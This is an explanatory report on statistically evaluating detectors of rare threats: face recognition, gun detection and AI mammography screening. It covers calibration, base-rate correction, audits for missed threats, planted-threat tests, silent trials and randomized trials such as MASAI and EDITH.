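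The deployment records can't show how many listed people passed unrecognized. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, estimated this in a 2023 test by sending volunteers whose photographs were on a watch list through real crowds. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognized 89% of them. With a watch list of 10,000 people, it wrongly flagged about 1 passerby in 6,000. The police have since said they use a stricter threshold of 0.64. This should reduce false alerts, but it should also reduce the share of listed people recognized unless the software has improved.

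A correct alert means only that the system recognized someone on the list. The 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, so precision was 46% if a threat means someone police have grounds to arrest. In some of the other cases, officers were checking whether people were obeying court-imposed restrictions. The police count these checks as successes, but civil liberties groups object that the system searched three million faces to produce these results, nearly all of them of people nobody was looking for.

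Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a disparity, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If 30% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 600 times. The software might make more mistakes with Black faces. The watch list might also contain a disproportionate number of Black people, giving Black passersby more chances to resemble someone on it. To separate the two explanations, the police would have to publish the ethnic makeup of the watch lists and of the crowds.

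## Can a detector's scores be corrected for a lower base rate?

Lawyers for the students in Baltimore County say that Omnilert's software gave a bag of chips a 90% probability of being a gun. People usually read such a percentage as the chance that the threat is real. That is correct only if threats are as common where the software is used as they were in the data behind the score. If threats are rarer and someone knows by how much, one multiplication corrects the score, but the difference is hard to measure when threats are rare.

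### Calibration and how to measure it

A detector is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the cases it scores at 10% is a threat. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, traces the idea to weather forecasting and notes that calibration holds for a particular mixture of cases. A detector calibrated on one mixture is unlikely to be calibrated on another.

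A *reliability diagram* shows how well calibrated a detector is. The developer sorts cases into groups by score and plots each group's average score against the share of its cases that are threats. The points of a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the size of each group. If group *b* contains $n_b$ of the *N* cases, then

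$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b - \text{share of threats}_b\bigr|$$

Unlike ECE, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each score and the truth (1 for a threat, 0 for a benign case), also depends on how well the detector can tell threats from benign cases. Where 1 case in 1,000 is a threat, a program that scores every case at 0.1% has an ECE of zero but never finds a threat. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, criticize the practice of judging probabilities by ECE instead of by *proper scoring rules*, which are measures, such as the Brier score, on which a forecaster does best by stating the true probabilities.

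If a developer trains and perfectly calibrates the detector with a d′ of 2 on equal numbers of threats and benign cases, its ECE on that mixture is zero. In the field, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its average score is about 22%, because nearly all cases are benign and benign cases average about 22%. Its ECE is then about 22 percentage points.

An error that large is easy to notice, but a detector with a small ECE can still have seriously wrong scores. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 cases, including 100 threats. It scores 99,800 of them at 0.08%, and 82 of those are threats, so these scores are almost right. It scores the other 200 at 90%, but only 18 of those, or 9%, are threats. The scores that set off alarms are ten times too high, yet the ECE is 0.16 percentage points because those 200 cases are only 0.2% of the total.

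The Brier score reveals this problem only by comparison. A score of 0.0023 looks excellent, but scoring every case at 0.1% would do better, at 0.0010. Correcting the 200 high scores to 9% lowers the Brier score to 0.00098, hardly better than the constant score, even though cases in that group are 90 times as likely as average to be threats. A developer checking a detector of rare threats should therefore make a separate plot of the cases that set off alarms.

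### Converting a score to a new base rate

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi_t$ be the base rate in the training data, π the base rate in the field, $p_t$ the score that the detector gives and *p* the probability that is right in the field. LR(x) is the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the case. Then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}\,LR(x), \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,LR(x)$$

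If threats and benign cases look the same in both places, LR(x) is the same in both equations. Dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

The corrected odds are the score's odds multiplied by the ratio of field odds to training odds. With balanced training data, the training odds are 1. At a field base rate of 1 in 1,000, the field odds are 1 to 999. A score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

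| Score after balanced training | Probability at 1 in 100 | Probability at 1 in 1,000 | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Tasche (2025) reports in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that a version of the formula dates from 1979 or earlier, and that the formula is popular in credit risk management, where lenders adjust estimated probabilities of default to a new overall rate.

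The correction lowers the scores but keeps them in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, as Tasche proves. If the operator converts the cut-off along with the scores, the same cases set off alarms as before. If the operator keeps a cut-off of 50%, only raw scores above 99.9% pass it at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For the detector with a d′ of 2, that is the threshold of 4.45, which catches 0.7% of threats. The correction cannot make a weak detector useful, but it does stop the screen from displaying 90% when the chance of a threat is below 1%.

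### Estimating the base rate without labels

The formula needs the field base rate, which operators seldom know. They do know how many cases set off an alarm. Let *a* be the share of cases flagged. Some are real threats and some are benign, so

$$a = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

Solving for π gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

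$$\hat\pi = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

One correction estimates the base rate from the number of alarms. It subtracts the alarms that benign cases would cause and scales up the rest to allow for missed threats. Other fields developed the same idea separately. Epidemiologists had a version in 1966, and machine learning researchers have called it "adjusted classify and count" since 2008.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, rediscovered the method and popularized it as *black-box shift estimation*. Like older versions, it works for any number of categories. The user measures how often the program assigns items from each true category to each predicted category, counts the predictions on unlabeled field data, and solves linear equations for the true proportions. The program's scores need not be calibrated, but its error rates must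 differ between categories, or the equations have no unique solution. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, and that its error bound is larger for weak classifiers and for large changes in the category proportions.

Their example is a program that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and the program flags about 0.1% of them. In January it flags 5%. If it detects 60% of cases, its false positive rate in August must have been about 0.04%, and the formula puts the share of patients with pneumonia in January at 8.3%. At that false positive rate, patients without pneumonia would account for very few of January's alarms, so the estimate is fairly secure.

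Another method, from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), estimates the field base rate from the scores themselves instead of from alarm counts. The first estimate is the training base rate. Each step corrects every field score for the current estimate and takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, until the estimate stops changing. For the balanced detector with a d′ of 2 and a true base rate of 1 in 1,000, the estimate goes from 50% to about 22%, then to about 11%, and keeps falling.

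Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of each class and tested them on unequal mixtures.

| Test data | True base rate | Estimate from averaged scores | Estimate from counted alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Artificial | 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

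Correcting the scores with these rough estimates raised the share of correct verdicts on the diabetes data from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% that the true base rate would have given. But at 10%, the lowest base rate that Saerens and colleagues tested, the estimate was 4.7 percentage points too high. The same error at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would make the estimate 48 times the true rate.

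### Why the estimates fail for rare threats

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 0.12% of cases in the field, and testing has narrowed its false positive rate to between 0.08% and 0.12%. If the false positive rate is 0.08%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of 0.04 / 89.92, or about 0.044% (1 in 2,200). If it is 0.12%, false positives would account for every alarm, and the estimated base rate is zero. If the detector was trained on balanced data, a raw score of 99.9% could therefore mean a probability anywhere from 0% to 31%.

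Even careful testing leaves a range this wide for the false positive rate. A test on 100,000 benign cases would yield about 100 false alarms, give or take 20, which is a rate of 0.08% to 0.12%. To distinguish a base rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero, the developer would need roughly half a million benign test cases. Running the detector longer in the field doesn't help, because more unlabeled cases improve the estimate of the alarm rate but not of the false positive rate.

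The same problem arises at higher base rates when the test sample is small. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a rapid HIV test in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The formula lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false positive rate came from a study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and −1% if two had.

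Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) say in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the formula often produces negative estimates in antibody surveys. They also object that the usual calculation treats the error rates as exactly known. Bayesian versions rule out negative values by starting from a range of plausible base rates, but when the data can't distinguish zero from 1 in 2,200, the answer depends largely on that range.

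Averaging the scores avoids the need for a false positive rate but requires very accurate scores. Maximum likelihood estimation of this kind reaches the true base rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate neural networks by adjusting a single number, leaves their average predictions systematically off, even on data from the same source. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an average error of a tenth of a percentage point is as large as the base rate itself.

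### When the score distributions change

All these methods assume prior shift, meaning that only the base rate changes. They can go wrong if the scores of threats or of benign cases change too. This often happens with medical tests, and it happens with gun detectors when look-alikes are more common in the field than in the test set.

If a detector's error rates change, the estimated base rate can be believable but wrong. Suppose a gun detector's false positive rate is 0.08% in dry weather and 0.12% when people carry umbrellas, and nobody has a gun. On a rainy day the alarm rate rises to 0.12%, and an operator who uses the dry-weather rate estimates that 1 person in 2,200 is armed. Correcting the scores with that estimate then makes people with umbrellas look more likely to be armed. The opposite error occurs if attackers learn to hide their weapons better and sensitivity falls from 90% to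 45% without the operator knowing, because the estimated base rate is then half the true one. The operator can't detect either mistake from unlabeled data.

Prior shift makes most sense when the category produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms or a gun produces a shape on camera, and little sense when the evidence comes first. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather, where today's conditions lead to tomorrow's rain. Weather forecasters assume *covariate shift*, meaning that some conditions become more common but the chance of rain under given conditions stays the same. Correct probabilities then need no adjustment for a new base rate. Pretrial risk scores are closer to the weather case than to the gun case, because a defendant's record precedes any new offense.

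Choosing the wrong assumption matters most for the highest scores. Tasche shows that the new base rate alone doesn't determine the correction, because many adjustments produce the same average. One alternative to the prior-shift correction multiplies every probability by the same constant. For the balanced detector with a d′ of 2 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the constant is about 0.0044. Both corrections average 0.1% and rank the cases identically, but a raw score of 99.9% becomes 50% under prior shift and 0.4% with the constant.

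Recent methods mostly handle one kind of shift at a time. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reduced calibration error in simulations of covariate shift, but it assumes that the probability of each category given the evidence is the same before and after the shift. That assumption fails when only the base rate changes. Moreo describes separate methods for each kind of shift. One team called its change from balanced training data to uneven field data covariate shift, but Moreo thinks prior shift describes it better.

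Tasche analyzes *factorizable joint shift*, in which the field data differ from the training data by one factor that depends on the evidence and another that depends on the category. The correction multiplies the odds by one extra constant, chosen so that the corrected scores average to the known base rate. This works for any mixture of evidence, but the user must know the base rate and assume that the shift has this form. Lipton and colleagues note that the problem has no solution without some assumption about what stays the same.

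### Ranks instead of probabilities

If probabilities are this fragile, a detector could report only how suspicious a case is compared with others. Altman (2026) recommends this in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*. Wolff-Parkinson-White (WPW) is a heart disorder that can cause sudden death and leaves a subtle mark on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Altman pooled 66,951 recordings from a German and a Chinese archive, and 142 of them showed the mark.

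Altman argues that a correct probability would be small even for a suspicious recording, so a doctor might ignore it, and that the same probability would be wrong at a hospital with a different base rate. One detector's raw score for marking the top 1% of recordings was also 2.7 times higher in the German archive than in the Chinese one. A model trained on the German data still ranked the Chinese recordings well, with an AUROC of 0.963. The final system therefore reports a percentile, the position of a recording's score within a fixed set of reference scores, and sorts the percentiles into named levels.

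The table omits the lowest level. Each row covers all recordings at that level or higher. The last column is calculated from Altman's figures for a base rate of 2 in 10,000, assuming the same error rates.

| Level | Recordings flagged per 1,000 | WPW cases caught | Precision in the archives (about 2 in 1,000) | Precision at 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9 | 93% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 5.8 | 81% | 30% | 4% |
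| High | 2.0 | 70% | 76% | 22% |
| Very high | 1.0 | 43% | 91% | 48% |

These results are impressive for such a rare condition, but they come from the data Altman used to choose the models. On 6,713 recordings held back until the end, the system caught 8 of 14 cases and raised three false alarms.

The percentile score doesn't include the base rate, but the reader still needs that rate to know what "high" means. Altman ran the system on a third archive, from the US state of Georgia, where only 2 of 10,344 recordings carried the WPW label. All nine recordings that reached the top two levels were false alarms. Altman says each hospital must measure precision again. Fixed reference scores also don't fully correct for differing scales, since a hospital whose equipment produces lower raw scores would get lower percentiles too. This wasn't a noticeable problem in the Georgia archive, where 89% of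 recordings fell in the lowest level, against 90% in the original data.

Altman cites a much larger study as support. *Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,566,626 recordings that 87,836 people in China made with portable devices. Software flagged 16,457 of them, and users could ask a cardiologist to check any result.

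The probabilities were badly wrong. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169. Giving every recording a probability of 0.11%, the share of WPW among the recordings that cardiologists checked at users' request, would have scored about 0.001. Huang and colleagues also fitted a line relating the log odds of the scores to the log odds of having the disorder. Its slope was 0.20 and its intercept −6.66, so a score of 90% corresponded to a probability of about 0.2% and a score of 10% to about 0.08%. A change in base rate alone would shift the intercept and leave the slope at 1, so correcting for the base rate would not have repaired these scores.

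The evidence that the ranking held up is weaker than Altman suggests. The AUROC was only 0.67. Huang and colleagues point out that true cases in the top 15% of scores had an average score of 0.92, but cases selected for high scores will have a high average whether or not the detector ranks well.

The labels also came from a skewed sample of recordings. Users who received an alarm were nine times as likely as others to ask for a review, so alarms made up 4.1% of the reviewed recordings but 0.46% of all recordings. The reported false positive rate of 4.1% comes from that sample. Combining it with the reported sensitivity of 45.5% and the overall alarm rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible base rate of −9%. Huang and colleagues instead had cardiologists check 500 randomly chosen alarms that no user had asked about, and 5.6% were real, compared with 1.3% of the alarms that users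 had submitted.

A rank is enough for a cardiologist who can read 20 recordings a day and wants the most suspicious ones first. A school official deciding whether one alarm justifies calling armed police needs a probability, because the decision depends on how likely the gun is to be real. To address Altman's reasonable worry that people will dismiss small percentages, the display could say that about 1 in 11 such alarms is real, which is 90 times the usual rate. If the base rate is as uncertain as it was for the detector that flagged 0.12% of cases, the display should give a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

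## How can a detector be tested where it will be used?

The range of probabilities on a guard's screen narrows only if someone collects data in the building or network that the detector monitors. Most sites don't know the detector's false positive rate, its sensitivity or the base rate of threats. An operator can estimate the false positive rate with fairly little effort by checking the alarms and dividing the number of false ones by the number of cases the detector examined. Estimating the sensitivity and the base rate requires a search for missed threats.

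### The rule of three

Suppose a detector examines *n* benign cases and raises no false alarm. Its false positive rate *f* may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting no false alarm is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector with a false alarm rate above 3/*n* would raise at least one false alarm in *n* harmless cases more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. NIST's *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), an expert group's report on fingerprint work, applies it to examiners who pass 100 realistic blind tests without a false identification. Their error rate could still be as high as 3%. That bound is very cautious because it corresponds to assuming beforehand that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally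 likely.

Axelsson's small site needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector achieves this takes about 300,000 benign cases with no false alarms, or more if any occur.

| Rate to rule out | Benign cases needed, no false alarms | With one false alarm | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
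| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1,050,000 |

A good detector can fail the shortest version of the test. If its true false-alarm rate is 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 300,000 cases. A developer should therefore plan a longer test and decide beforehand how many false alarms to allow.

Past cases can show how often a detector errs only if someone would have noticed the errors. In *United States v. Baines*, a former FBI supervisor testified that the bureau made about one wrong fingerprint identification every 11 years, in roughly a million comparisons a year, or one error in 11 million. But critics cited by NIST point out that most identifications are never challenged, because the defendant pleads guilty or the defense doesn't pay for a second opinion. Dividing the known errors by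 all comparisons counts millions of unchecked results as correct.

### Many frames from one camera

A camera recording ten frames a second produces 300,000 frames in eight hours and twenty minutes, but they may all show the same corridor in the same light, with the same fire extinguisher on the wall. If the extinguisher doesn't set off the detector in the first frame, it probably won't in the rest.

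Survey statisticians have a rough formula for the loss. If each camera supplies *m* cases, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same camera, then *n* cases are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 300,000 frames from 30 cameras, 10,000 from each, with a correlation of only 0.01. They are worth about 3,000 independent frames, so a test without a false alarm rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Few developers know ρ, and very rare errors may cluster more tightly than one correlation can describe. A safer check is to count the cameras. If none of 30 cameras gives a false alarm, up to 10% of similar cameras elsewhere might still do so regularly.

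The same caution applies to people. Students at Hempfield bring mostly the same things to school every day, and some users ask an AI agent for similar tasks every day, so each person supplies far fewer independent cases than school days or sessions.

Equipment also matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google's software reading mammograms from 115,973 British women. The software recommended further tests for 6.3% of the women imaged on an older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model by the same manufacturer. Including more women imaged on the older machine would have made the 6.3% figure more precise but would not have revealed the higher rate on the newer one.

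### Looking for missed threats

A team that follows up only alarms does not find the threats its detector missed, which leads to verification bias. The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases that set off no alarm. If 1 in 100,000 such cases is a missed threat, finding ten takes about a million audits. At a minute each, that is about eight years of full-time work for one person.

An audit that finds ten missed threats gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the detector has caught 900 threats among 10 million cases, and an audit of a million unflagged cases finds ten more. The detector has then probably missed between about 50 and 180 threats in total, so its sensitivity is between 83% and 95%.

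A small audit that finds no missed threats is weak evidence of a detector's sensitivity. In the first table of counts, the detector caught 90 threats and left 98,911 cases unflagged. If auditors check 1,000 of the unflagged cases and find no threats, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that are threats, or nearly 300 missed threats. The audit is therefore consistent with a sensitivity from 23% to 100%.

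Auditors make mistakes too. When threats are rare, even a low rate of wrong labels can produce more false finds than real ones, so each find needs a second check. Auditors probably miss some threats as well. Two auditors who agree may both be wrong, because agreement shows only that a result is reproducible, as NIST notes about fingerprint examiners.

Misses are easier to count in medicine, because a missed cancer usually comes to light later, while no comparable record exists for a gun that a student carries past a camera and takes home again. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months. Screening had found 876 cancers at the start, and another 1,125 appeared afterward, either between screenings or at the next one. The software's sensitivity was 91.3% for the first group alone. For all the cancers it was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The lower figures somewhat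 understate performance, since some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the first screening.

### Audits weighted by score

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on cases that scored just below the threshold. The table divides the 98,911 unflagged cases into three bands, and the number of the ten missed threats in each band is invented.

| Score | Cases | Missed threats | Cases audited | Chance of being audited | Weight of each miss found |
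|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 9,911 | 3 | 1,982 | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| Low | 88,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 88 | 88 |

Auditors who check these 3,982 cases find between six and seven missed threats on average, while a random audit of the same size would find 0.4. Without a correction, the rate of missed threats among unflagged cases would appear to be 1 in 600, when it is actually 1 in 9,900. To correct this, the auditors weight each miss by the number of cases it represents, which is one divided by its chance of being audited. The weighted total is 6 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 + (1/88) × 88, or ten. Cronin and Vickers's correction for the cancer scan used the same arithmetic, counting each cancer found after a normal scan ten times.

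The weighted estimate is right on average but usually wrong in a particular audit. In 87 audits out of 88, nobody finds the threat in the low band and the estimate is about nine. In the other audit, it is about 97. When auditors find nothing among the 1,000 low-scoring cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 264 missed threats in the low band. The detector would have rated these threats as harmless, and they would include any by attackers who have learned to evade it.

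Auditors can improve their odds of finding real threats by using evidence from outside the detector, such as a tip or an alarm from a different kind of system, to choose some of the cases they check. Every case still needs some chance of selection, however small, because weighting the results can't account for a group that nobody checks.

### Planted threats

Airports can also measure misses with threat image projection software, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The software records whether the screener reacts, then reveals that the item was artificial. The tester knows where every inserted threat is, so nobody has to search for misses.

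Planting test threats makes the required sample much smaller. If a detector or screener catches 360 of 400 planted threats, sensitivity is 90%, give or take three percentage points. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 10% after a test that catches all 30 planted guns. Hundreds of planted threats are enough for a useful estimate of sensitivity, but estimating the false positive rate may take hundreds of thousands of benign cases.

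The estimate applies only to threats like the planted ones. Testing screeners with a library of familiar pistols doesn't measure how they would handle a weapon missing from the library. Inserting a picture of a weapon into an X-ray image tests the screener but not the scanner, because the scanner never has to image the weapon itself. Testing a gun detector requires someone to carry a replica past the actual cameras, at the usual distances and in the usual light. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested face recognition in a similar way, by sending volunteers through real crowds.

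Planted threats can't be used to estimate how common real ones are, and they also change the screeners' work. If 2% of bags contain an artificial weapon, the screeners work at a base rate of at least 2% and will probably miss fewer weapons than if almost every bag were harmless. The measured sensitivity then holds only as long as the planting continues, which is a good reason to make it permanent.

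People may also behave differently if they know about the test. NIST concluded that fully blind tests of fingerprint laboratories are possible but may be too expensive on a large scale, because the police would have to disguise each test as an ordinary case. The commission that designs tests for European DNA laboratories considered simulated cases and rejected them as extremely difficult to arrange. In a school, a blind test could bring armed officers to an actor holding a replica, so the officers have to know beforehand, and the test can't show how they would respond to a real alert.

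### Silent running

Before anyone acts on a detector's alarms, the operator can run it silently. The detector examines real cases as they arrive and records its verdicts in a log that the staff on duty don't see. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as testing in the intended setting without affecting patient care or the institution's operations. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital evaluation in Britain that began this way, partly so that the software's errors could not delay anyone's treatment.

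Kelly and colleagues ran their mammography software silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, on 9,266 cases. They had set its threshold with data from 2016. After about two weeks, the software was recommending far more recalls than intended, so they made the threshold stricter for the remaining four weeks.

| | Software, first threshold | First human reader, same weeks | Software, stricter threshold | First human reader, same weeks |
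|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The older results did not show that the scores would shift. The AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both periods. Screening found cancer in about 0.8% of women in both, so correcting for a new base rate would have changed nothing. After the adjustment, the second service's recall rate was still twice the human reader's.

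Running a detector beside an existing process also gives a rough estimate of the threats that both miss. Suppose the guards and the detector catch the same 60 threats, the detector catches another 30, and the guards catch another ten. The detector caught 60 of the guards' 70, or 86%. If it catches the same share of all threats, its 90 catches imply a total of 105, so both missed about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if the guards and the detector tend to miss the same threats, which is likely when both rely on camera footage.

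Silent running can't show how people will respond to the alarms. *High Time for Pathology AI* says that silent running can assess things such as accuracy on incoming cases, speed and technical failures, but can't directly establish a reduction in workload. A weapon detector running silently might also log a real gun while nobody reacts. One solution is to let a single trained reviewer watch the log and call the police if necessary, though the test is then no longer completely silent.

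Hospitals have no agreed procedure for silent trials. A review found large differences in how researchers run them and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

### A randomized trial with 105,934 women

After running the detector silently, the operator can let reviewers act on its alarms in part of the traffic and keep the old process for the rest. Breast cancer screening is the best model for this because the condition is rare, some missed cases surface later, and researchers have randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

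The largest completed trial is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decisions.

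The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, the trial's equivalent of missed threats. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided beforehand that the new process would pass if the largest plausible increase in this rate was no more than 20%.

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the recall figures for the first 80,033 women, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the rate of cancers found at screening. The other figures in the table come from the main results.

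| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 28.3% | 24.8% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The new process therefore narrowly passed, but the result doesn't prove that it prevents interval cancers. The evidence for its higher sensitivity is stronger. But screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still help, and the European panel notes that most were small, invasive cancers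 that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial tested software, thresholds and radiologists together, so its results apply to that combination. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares six studies in which the effect of AI on the recall rate ranged from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. It attributes the variation to where each screening program set its threshold and how it settled disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

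MASAI also shows how much data such a trial needs. It found only about 175 interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women, at a base rate of roughly 8 cancers per 1,000 women. If a threat were a hundred times rarer, a trial would have to screen about ten million items to count as many misses.

Britain has begun a larger trial, called EDITH. It started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, as Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The registered design, in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centers and three ways of reading mammograms:

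- Two human experts, as now.
- One expert, with AI as the second reader.
- AI first, to decide whether one or two experts read the images.

EDITH randomizes whole clinic days instead of individual women. Women screened on the same day at the same center have more in common than women in general, so the analysis allows for this grouping. The researchers decided in advance that an AI process must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women to count as a meaningful improvement, and that it may cause no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. If the software can't read an image, two experts read it, but the woman still counts in the AI group, so the results will describe the process as hospitals would use it.

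Few products are tested where they will be used. HealthDay (2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized 1,357 medical devices that use AI, but researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

### Watching for drift

A detector that passes a trial may later stop working well, because cameras age, software changes and attackers adapt. The number of alarms reveals some of these changes within days, but a fall in sensitivity takes much longer to notice. In the silent trial in London, screening found about 12 cancers a week. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have meant roughly one more missed cancer a week, which is less than the ordinary variation. Many of the missed cancers would have been found only at the next screening, three years later. Kelly and colleagues saw large differences from week to week even without a fault,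 and warn that drift is hard to detect when cancer is rare.

Resetting the threshold whenever the alarm rate leaves its target is risky, because the alarm count doesn't show why the rate changed. If more people really were carrying guns, raising the threshold to bring the rate back down would make the detector miss more of them. An operator should first investigate a sample of the new alarms. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases after every update lets the operator distinguish changes in the software from changes in the world, and regularly planting test threats gives an early sign if sensitivity has fallen. After new cameras are installed, the detector should run silently again for a period.

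Organizations rarely document how they do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical systems, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use. One of EDITH's stated aims is to develop a method for monitoring the software if Britain adopts it nationally.

### What a test report should contain

Medical researchers have turned many of these lessons into standards. STARD, a 30-item checklist from 2015, lists what a paper on a diagnostic test should report, including the full table of correct and wrong results, how the researchers handled missing or unclear ones, and which other conditions the people without the disease had. QUADAS-2, from 2011, is a set of questions for judging whether such a study is biased. The questions include whether the researchers enrolled patients consecutively or at random, whether they fixed the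 threshold beforehand, whether everyone received the same reference standard, and whether the people who applied it knew the test's result. Many tests of threat detectors would fail the first question because the developers collected the threats and the benign cases separately.

Fixing the threshold beforehand means choosing it on different cases from those in the test. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* shows how to do this while still tuning the threshold locally. The software's developer chose a threshold for each of two British centers from 10,000 local cases. The researchers removed every image of those women, from any year, before selecting 50,000 others for the test.

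A report also has to account for cases where the detector or examiner gave no verdict. NIST argues that a jury needs error rates that leave out inconclusive answers, since it hears only about identifications and exclusions, while the police need rates that include them. In the 2011 study by Ulery and colleagues, fingerprint examiners identified 89% of same-finger pairs with inconclusive answers left out and 61% with them included. NIST gives both figures, and a software developer could do the same for files a detector can't read.

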